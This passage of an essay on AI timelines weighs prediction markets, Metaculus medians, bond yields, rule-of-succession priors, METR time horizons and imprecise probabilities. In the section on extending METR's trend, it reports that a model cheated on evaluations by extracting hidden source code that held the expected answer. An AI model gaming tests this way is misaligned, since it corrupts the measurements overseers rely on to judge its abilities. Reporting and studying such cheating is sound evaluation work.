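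In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% interest on positions in only 13 listed events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as we would expect if paying interest makes prices more accurate. But the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and kinds of questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

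Cheap contracts may also be overpriced because of favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much compared with those on likely ones. Burgi, Deng and Whelan found this bias on Kalshi and could reproduce it by assuming that traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The price of a contract on an AI milestone could therefore drift up from the 3 cents a sceptic would pay to 5 or 6 cents without any news about AI.

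### Prices on AI milestones

Real-money contracts on AGI mostly ask what a company will announce. Kalshi's contract pays out "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source for the outcome. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on which people can trade the contract, showed these prices in April 2026:

| Deadline | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
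| Before 2027 | 15 cents |
| Before 2028 | 26 cents |
| Before 2030 | 44 cents |

If we read these prices as probabilities, the chance of a first announcement is about 13% a year from 2027 to 2029. At that rate, OpenAI would have an 86% chance of announcing AGI by the end of 2039, more than four times the roughly 20% estimated from LEAP's expert medians. Traders may be more optimistic than LEAP's experts, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, since OpenAI could announce AGI long before the 2039 system exists. The prices also predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

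Polymarket's version is a bet on whether OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" before 2027. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an announcement in 2026 at 11% to 15%. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, 504 people had traded $78,000 on the question by 11 June 2026. The previous year's version had $358,000 in trades and ended with "no" trading at 99.9 cents.

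People trade little money on AGI contracts with distant deadlines. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that by 28 October people had traded $6 million on when Anthropic would list its shares, and about $3 million on its value at the end of the first day. Those contracts are more attractive than the AGI ones because they will pay out sooner and their outcomes are easier to check.

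With so little money at stake, a few traders can set the price, and nobody earns much by researching the question. Trading costs make this worse, because people can't profit from correcting errors smaller than the cost. Dubach argues in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that prices reflect less of what traders know when trading costs are higher. Kalshi has a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before he dies or before August 2099, whichever comes first. Data on Hugging Face from April 2026 show that traders could buy "yes" for 13 cents or sell it for 10 cents. A trader who thought the true chance was 12% couldn't expect to profit from either trade.

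High volume doesn't guarantee an informative price either. When a Polymarket user sponsored rewards for people who placed orders on a contract about Jesus's return, traders exchanged more than $29 million in a day, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*. Most of them presumably wanted the rewards and had no new information about the outcome.

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market on one of Metaculus's AGI questions. In April 2026, the average expected date on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 2036, but only 23 people had traded.

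### Disputed outcomes and worthless winnings

Traders in an AGI contract also have to predict how the exchange will settle it. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody objects. Disputed cases can go to a vote on UMA, the outside system that Polymarket uses to settle contracts. Kalshi's rules let the exchange choose a fair split between the two sides if missing data or another problem makes the outcome impossible to determine. Metaculus has a resolution council, according to Longterm Wiki. According to Astral Codex Ten, the exchanges have handled disputes about as well as they could, but those disputes were mostly about recent events with public records.

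A question about professionals in every office job would be much harder to settle. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that nobody will be able to decide whether the 2039 system exists, in which case each side gets 50 cents. If they think a "yes" is 20% likely when the question can be decided, the price before any discount should be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 cents. The OpenAI contracts avoid most of this problem by settling on an announcement, but traders could still disagree about whether an OpenAI executive who says that "the AGI era has begun" has announced that the company created AGI.

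As with the bet on the end of the world, the winnings may also be worthless if the event occurs, and this lowers the price of "yes". Suppose a trader thinks the 2039 system has a 20% probability, but that money will be useless to them in half of those cases, because of a catastrophe or because almost everything is free. They should pay no more than 10 cents for "yes", even if waiting costs nothing. Metaculus users don't have this reason to lower their forecasts.

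### Metaculus's two AGI dates

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and each requires a single system to pass several tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| **Knowledge and reasoning** | 90% on a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and 90% on interview-level programming problems |
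| **Practical skill** | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot |
| **Earlier median** | October 2026 (as of December 2024) | April 2030 (as of February 2025) |
| **Median in July 2026** | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The earlier medians come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The latest medians come from Metaculus' own list of AGI questions. Longterm Wiki's copy of the general AI question shows a median of September 2032 in March 2026, so most of that change had already happened by then.

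A median forecast moves later when time passes and the event hasn't happened, which can explain why both dates moved later during a period of rapid progress in AI. In December 2024, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving before September 2025 and a 50% chance of arriving before mid-October 2026. By late July 2026, the dates to which they had assigned about 45% of their probability had passed. If we remove that 45% and spread the remaining probability evenly within each quarter of the original distribution, the median moves to early 2029, a few months later than the actual median. The same calculation for the stronger question gives late 2033, about a year later than the actual median. Spreading the probability evenly probably makes the calculated dates a little too late, but there is no sign that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

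The weaker question may also remain open because no one has run the tests. AI systems can very probably already pass the written tests, but the Loebner Prize no longer exists, and companies have little commercial reason to have their best model play a 1984 video game. None of the tests requires a system to do a job, so the August 2028 median is a very poor guide to the 2039 question.

The stronger question's milestone is closer to the 2039 system, but still far from it. 80,000 Hours found two faults in the question, and it also sets no limit on cost. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave this milestone a 75% chance of arriving before April 2038, so their probability for the end of 2039 must have been higher. LEAP's figure for the 2039 system is about 20%. At least part of the gap comes from the different definitions, though the two groups may also disagree about AI. In Manifold's market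 *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the probability of "yes" at 76%.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Bond markets are much larger than any market in AI contracts, and bond prices may already contain a forecast of AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this case in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.) They consider transformative AI, which would either make the economy grow by something like 30% a year or kill everyone. Their argument has five steps:

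1. People prefer to spread their spending over their lives. If they expect to be much richer in twenty years, they will save less and borrow more now.
2. If they expect to be dead in twenty years, they also have little reason to save.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. Good and bad outcomes from AI therefore push rates in the same direction.
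4. Long-term real rates were low. In January 2023, 30-year US government bonds with protection against inflation paid about 1.5% a year.
5. Investors therefore didn't expect transformative AI within the next few decades. Anyone who thinks they are wrong can profit by betting that rates will rise.

A standard formula from economics combines the first two steps:

real interest rate = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If g rises to 30%, the real rate rises to 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found support for this link in data from many countries, where higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth.

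The formula assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. A 20% chance of transformative AI would raise interest rates much less than certainty would. Suppose investors think transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and that if it arrives, a 30-year bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to them because they would be either very rich or dead. They should value the bond at 80% of what they would otherwise pay, which raises its yield by −ln(0.8)/30, or about 0.7 percentage points. A probability of 50% would raise it by 2.3 points. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence against investors being nearly certain of transformative AI, but weak evidence against their giving it a 20% chance.

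Many other things can move interest rates by 0.7 percentage points. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds was around 2.5% in 2025, about a percentage point higher than when the argument first appeared. Investors may have started to expect faster growth from AI, but government borrowing and central bank policy could also explain the rise.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If people expect AI to take their jobs and most of the gains to go to its owners, they may save more, which would lower rates. They may also save more if they expect AI to create things worth waiting for, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Investors who spot a mispricing may also be unable to profit from it. A bet on higher rates pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Someone who expects extinction could borrow and spend the money now, but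 few people can borrow much at the rates governments pay.

The 2039 system might not affect growth much. Its definition allows it to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and at that price most employers would keep their staff. An investor could therefore be confident that it will arrive by 2039 without expecting 30% growth.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what we would expect if the releases had made transformative AI seem more likely. In their model, the fall means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, had become less likely. They may have done so because they had expected more from the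 new models. But there were few releases to study, and bond yields respond to so much other news that it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to AI.

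## Base rates and historical trends

A simple statistical rule has only a few inputs, and anyone can see what they are, which is not true of a market price. An analyst who uses such a rule has to change an input to get a different answer, and a critic can dispute that input and quickly redo the calculation. An expert who relies on judgment and wants AGI to arrive by 2039 can raise their estimate from 20% to 40% without explaining why.

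An analyst can get a low or a high probability for the 2039 system from the historical record, depending on the method. The estimate is low if it is based on how long people have tried to build AGI without success, and high if it is based on measuring how fast AI is improving and extrapolating the trend.

### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had already seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Simply dividing sunrises by days would give 100% even after three days, which is far too confident.

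AI researchers have not yet built AGI. After n years of failure, the same reasoning gives them a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year. Tom Davidson applied this rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He counted years of serious effort from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

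Davidson thought the probabilities from Laplace's rule were much too high. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so the scientists at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had treated each month as a trial instead of each year, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before anyone has failed. To do this, keep Laplace's one imaginary success and add imaginary failures until the success makes up a share f of the total. If f is 1/300, that takes 299 imaginary failures. Each real failure then adds one to the total, so after n of them

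chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/f)

For a longer period, multiply the chances of failing each year. After 70 failures, with f at 1/300, the chance of failing is 369/370 in the next year, 370/371 in the year after that, and so on up to 381/382 in the thirteenth year. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 369/382. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 13/382, or 3.4%. The same cancellation works for any values:

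P(success within m more trials) = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

For the 2039 question, if the first trial is 1957 and nobody builds the system by the end of 2026, n is 70 and m is 13. When f is 1/N, the rule also implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, which makes it easier to judge whether a value of f is reasonable.

| First-trial probability | In 1956, an even chance of success within | Chance by the end of 2039 |
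|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 3.4% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 7.1% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 15.5% |

This version of the rule can't give a probability above 13/83, or about 16%, however optimistic someone was in 1956. That is below the roughly 20% from LEAP's medians. The rule has no comparable lower limit, but a probability of 0.1% would require an f of about 1/12,900, which means thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than twelve thousand years. Seventy years of failure don't justify a probability that low by themselves. If f is 1/300, they only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370.

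### Davidson's choice of inputs

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on f, which Davidson had to derive from comparisons. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and found that they took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, his cautious estimate of f from it was 1/300 and his optimistic one was 1/50. He also reasoned that f should be below 1/130, because perhaps two inventions in history have transformed work and society as much as AGI might. Mathematicians have solved about one in 170 famous conjectures a year.

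His best data were on conjectures, but he considered them the least relevant. He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and said that others could reasonably choose numbers that differed from his by a factor of three or more.

Davidson's result for 2036, using calendar years as trials, was 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide to his report, mistakenly gives that figure as his best guess for the first-trial probability, which is an input. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given a result of about 15% for 2036.

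The other inputs matter less. Using half an imaginary success instead of one makes the estimate fall faster with each failure, but it only lowers Davidson's 4.2% for 2036 to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Starting it in 5000 BC, since one could argue that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. Weighting each year by the technological or economic progress made in it brings the estimate back to about 3%, because technology changed very slowly in the ancient world.

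### What counts as an attempt

A more serious objection is that calendar years are the wrong unit for trials. A year in which a few people worked on AI with primitive computers counts as much as 2026. In response, Davidson repeated the calculation with two other units.

The first was a 1% increase in all the research that people have ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years. If AI grew at the same rate as American research in general, about 4.3% a year, this would give the same results as calendar years. Davidson's preferred estimate of its actual growth was about 11%, so each year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as an ordinary year. For the 2039 question, the 70 years of failure become about 174 ordinary years and the 13 years to come become about 32. With f at 1/300,

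32 / (32 + 174 + 299) = 6.3%

or nearly twice the original answer. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but the future chances matter more when f is small.

Davidson's other unit was a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. With this unit, the estimate depends heavily on how much companies will spend. Suppose f is 1/300 for a calendar year and research counts for about five times as much as computing power. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run costs $100 million by that year, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate for this unit was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date.

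His overall estimate weighted each unit at 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible at 10%. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. The weights are explicit in the formula, but he chose them by intuition.

The AGI in Davidson's report also differs from the 2039 system. It can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than human cost, which is a higher standard for both ability and cost. The formula would give the same answer for either, because comparisons with past inventions are too loose for estimating how much harder one is than the other.

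The calculation also omits evidence about how close researchers have come to AGI. Davidson meant his result to be a prior that people would update with such evidence. In 2021, he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were so far from AGI. In 2026, it may make them too low. Since nobody has built AGI this year, 2026 counts as one more failure in the formula and slightly lowers the chance for 2027, regardless of how much AI improved.

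### Extending METR's trend

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that improvement. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

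The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 89 days since 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used median estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for two of its forecasters.

In May 2026, METR added an Anthropic model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would require a 125-fold increase from 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings.

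| Doubling time | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2030 |

The starting point has little effect on these dates. If the model's true horizon in May was 32 hours, one of the seven doublings had already happened, and each date comes three to six and a half months earlier. The doubling time matters more, because each month added to it delays the result by seven months.

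A newer result fits the middle row. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information about METR's update of 20 November. According to that report, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 16 hours to 40 by mid-October. Continuing from 40 hours at the new rate gives 2,000 hours in mid-2028.

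METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable applies to the tasks it was using in May. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by May few such tasks were left. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

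When a model passes almost every task, analysts' small decisions can change the result. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. At a four-month doubling time, 20% corresponds to less than six weeks of progress, so this correction barely changes the forecast.

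Cheating is harder to deal with. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer tasks but still warns that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

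### Why a long horizon is not the 2039 system

Even a perfectly measured horizon of 2,000 hours would not mean that AI could do a year of anyone's job. The people METR pays to do its tasks are new to them, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

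A 50% time horizon averages over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI system that reliably does only a third of accountants' work can't replace them.

METR found that time horizons in fields other than software follow similar exponential trends but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for the slowest kind of office work is a thousandth as long as the one for software, it needs ten more doublings to catch up, which moves the three dates in the table to mid-2030, early 2032 and mid-2035.

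All three dates are still before 2039, so the present gap between fields can't justify giving the 2039 system a probability of 20%. Someone who gives that estimate needs to expect the trend to slow a lot, think that much office work won't follow it, or doubt that horizons measure what employers need.

OpenAI's records of how its researchers use AI give some support to these doubts. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of under three or four hours, about a tenth of METR's.

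With a four-month doubling time, a constant tenfold gap would delay the forecast by only about 13 months. But Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

The OpenAI figures do show rapid progress over a longer period. In March, the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. They now do better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can complete 23% of the time has more than doubled in seven or eight months. On METR's latest trend, it would have roughly quadrupled. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the figures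 understate the progress. Naam is right that real work is a better test than a benchmark, but nobody has controlled for changes in these tasks.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model that turns trends like METR's into dates. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model works roughly like this:

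1. Project the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently software uses it.
2. Estimate how the time horizon grows with effective compute.
3. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and find when effective compute reaches the corresponding level.
4. Allow AI to speed up research as it improves, which makes effective compute grow faster and brings later milestones closer.
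5. Repeat this with many different values for the uncertain inputs to get a probability for each date.

METR's data inform the second step, but nobody can measure the answer to the third. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo judged that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year at an 80% success rate, down from his earlier estimate of three years. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the milestone forward by about six months. Along with faster doubling times, it helped move his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

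The second step involves a judgement too, about the shape of the curve. The forecasters thought that each doubling might take less time than the one before, a pattern they call superexponential growth. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. The total time for all the doublings never exceeds 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. On this curve, going from a horizon of one year to a thousand years takes about 12 months, compared with 40 months if every doubling took four.

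The superexponential curve was a main target of titotal, the blogger who explained the error in the LEAP report. titotal examined an earlier model, which the same group had used to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. titotal found little empirical support for the model as a whole and none for the curve, whose exact form seemed arbitrary. Parts of the code also didn't match the written description. titotal advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty instead of basing major decisions on such a model.

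Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them. They admitted that a graph they had publicised didn't show a typical result of the model. They also agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but they defended the general idea of superexponential growth. They argued that going from projects of 100 years to projects of 1,000 years probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. Without superexponential growth, their probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10%. They preferred guessing at an important factor to leaving it out, and challenged their critics to produce a better model.

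The reply is right that leaving out acceleration is also an assumption, since it means assuming a constant doubling time. But it gives no reason to trust one accelerating curve over another, and a critic can show that a model is unreliable without having a better one. METR's data are inconclusive. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Since then, the difference between doubling times of 196 and 89 days has shown that growth sped up at some point. This could have been a one-time change or the start of continuing acceleration.

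### Measuring the speed-up directly

The forecasters have since moved away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list the uncertain target and the disagreement about superexponential growth as major weaknesses of the old method. They now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

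months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The table shows the result of this simple version and the effect of changing one input.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated | September 2027 |
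| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, the bottom of that range | May 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift is pure judgement, but it now makes a difference of only a few months. The present uplift makes a much larger difference, and the evidence about it conflicts. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thought its own range was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, though Kokotajlo lengthened it out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

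The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached it.

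They also adjust the model's results by hand. Brendan Halstead's results showed a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also made his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the earlier model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks that was the right decision.

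METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to AI. In their latest update, from November, Lifland and colleagues respond to this estimate by calculating that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with AI uplift further behind than the other measures.

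Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for this reversal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's published report. He adds that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely.

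These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, but the 2039 question allows for a slowdown. Suppose someone gives the 2039 system an 80% chance if nobody slows AI down and a 30% chance if governments or companies do. Suppose they also think a major slowdown is 40% likely, an estimate that can't come from trends in AI performance. Their overall probability is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

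Someone who starts from the rule of succession can update on all these trends, as Davidson intended. Getting from 3.4% to 50% takes a combined Bayes factor of about 28, and getting there from Laplace's 15.5% takes about 5.5. The Bayes factors for METR's horizons, OpenAI's records and the speed-up at Anthropic can't simply be multiplied together, because all three trends partly reflect the same improvement in a few companies' models. They are also mostly about software and AI research, so their weight depends on how likely such rapid progress would be if AI still couldn't do every other kind of office job in 2039.

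## Interval-valued priors and the bounds they give

Before any evidence about recent progress, the rule of succession gives the 2039 system a probability of 3.4% if the first-trial probability was 1/300, and 15.5% if it was 1/2. An analyst can pick one of these values and defend it, or keep every prior the evidence allows, calculate the probability under each one, and report the lowest and the highest.

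The philosopher Isaac Levi gave a reason for using an interval. People who won't name a single probability may be clear about what they believe, and may have judged that on the available evidence any exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

Treating all possibilities alike still involves an arbitrary choice, because there is more than one way to do it. Suppose we know only that the yearly chance of success is between 0.1% and 10%. If every chance in that range is equally plausible, the middle value is about 5% a year, which means an average wait of about 20 years. But we could equally say that the average wait is between 10 and 1,000 years. If every wait in that range is equally plausible, the middle value is about 500 years, or 0.2% a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise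 Probabilities* (2014) credits a general version of this argument to the philosopher Jake Chandler. It also gives a real example from climate science, where modellers can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up. A set of priors can include both the one that treats all yearly chances alike and the one that treats all waits alike.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 throws will say the next throw has a 50% chance of heads, but so may someone who knows nothing about the coin. If they use sets of priors instead, the first person's probabilities will all be close to 50%, while the second person's can range from 0% to 100%.

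### Credal sets and betting prices

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a person treats as compatible with the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the 2039 system's arrival has a lower probability of 1.2% and an upper probability of 15.5%, the probability that the system doesn't arrive ranges from 84.5% to 98.8%.

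These bounds can also be read as betting prices. The usual definition of a credence assumes that anyone who refuses to buy a ticket at some price would sell it at that price. The statistician Cedric Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. In Walley's reading, the lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. With the range above, someone would pay up to £1.20 for a ticket paying £100 on the 2039 system and would sell one for £15.50 or more. At any price in between, they would neither buy nor sell.

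These prices still have to be consistent. A person who would pay £5 for a ticket on arrival by the end of 2032 and £7 for one on arrival from 2033 to 2039 must pay at least £12 for a ticket covering both periods. They can reasonably pay more. Suppose one committee member gives the two periods 5% and 12%, and another gives them 10% and 7%. The lower probabilities are 5% and 7%, but both members give the combined period 17%, so a ticket covering both is worth £17. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that connects the two readings: a person's buying prices are consistent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some credal set.

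The example also shows why an analyst should keep the set as well as the intervals. Someone who knew only that the two periods had probabilities of 5–10% and 7–12% would have to allow any probability from 12% to 22% for the whole span.

A gap between buying and selling prices might also help explain why people give later forecasts when a survey asks for the probability by a given year than when it asks for the year that matches a given probability. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, suggests that people asked for a year give one by which at least one of their distributions reaches the stated probability, while people asked for a probability give one that all their distributions support. With first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/2, the same person could then say that the system is 10% likely by 2034 but only 1.2% likely by 2039. The post offers this only as a possible explanation,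 and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Listing the priors

The simplest way to build a credal set is to list its members. For the 2039 system, the four first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/2 give an interval of 1.2–15.5%. Adding every weighted average of these priors to the set doesn't change the ends of the interval.

The ends of the interval depend entirely on the most extreme priors, which often have the least support. Without Laplace's 1/2, which Davidson rejected, the interval is 1.2–7.1%. Adding a first-trial probability of 1/10,000 would lower the bottom end to 0.1%. A list of priors is therefore only as good as the reasons for including its lowest and highest members. It can also miss whole families of priors, such as those that count trials by computing power instead of years.

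### Doubting a single prior

An analyst who has a favourite prior can instead say how much they doubt it. Statisticians call this contamination. If p is the favourite's probability for the event and ε is the amount of doubt, the set contains every mixture that gives the favourite a weight of 1 − ε and some other distribution a weight of ε. The other distribution can be anything, so

lower probability = (1 − ε)p

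upper probability = (1 − ε)p + ε

Suppose the analyst starts from Davidson's overall estimate of 8%, which was for 2036, and uses it for 2039. With a doubt of 0.2, the lower probability is 0.8 × 8% = 6.4% and the upper probability is 6.4% + 20% = 26.4%. The interval extends much further above 8% than below it because the unknown alternative could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and 8% is near the bottom of that range.

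The width of the interval always equals the doubt, ε. With ε at 0.2, every event has an upper probability of at least 20%, even one that the favourite prior rules out. This bound is too high if the analyst knows anything about the alternatives. If they are sure that no reasonable alternative would give the 2039 system less than 1% or more than 50%, the interval shrinks to 6.6–16.4%. Contamination is a quick way to show the effect of doubt, but someone also has to judge how large ε should be.

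### Walley's imprecise beta model

Laplace's rule is a flawed model of ignorance because its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If a year of AI research can end in success or failure, the rule gives success a starting probability of 1/2, but this drops to 1/3 if we add partial success as a third outcome. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley proposed a set of priors for someone who knows almost nothing at the start, chosen so that the model's answers don't depend on how the outcomes are divided. The version with only two outcomes is the imprecise beta model.

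The model treats a prior as a number of imaginary trials, as Laplace's rule does. The analyst fixes this number, s, which is the prior strength. The share of those trials that were successes can be anything between 0 and 1, and every possible share gives one member of the set. After n real trials with a successes, the chance of success in the next trial runs from

a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s)

In a worked example on R-universe, a site for statistical software, someone draws six marbles and one is red. The chance of red on the next draw is then 14.3–28.6% if s is 1, and 12.5–37.5% if s is 2.

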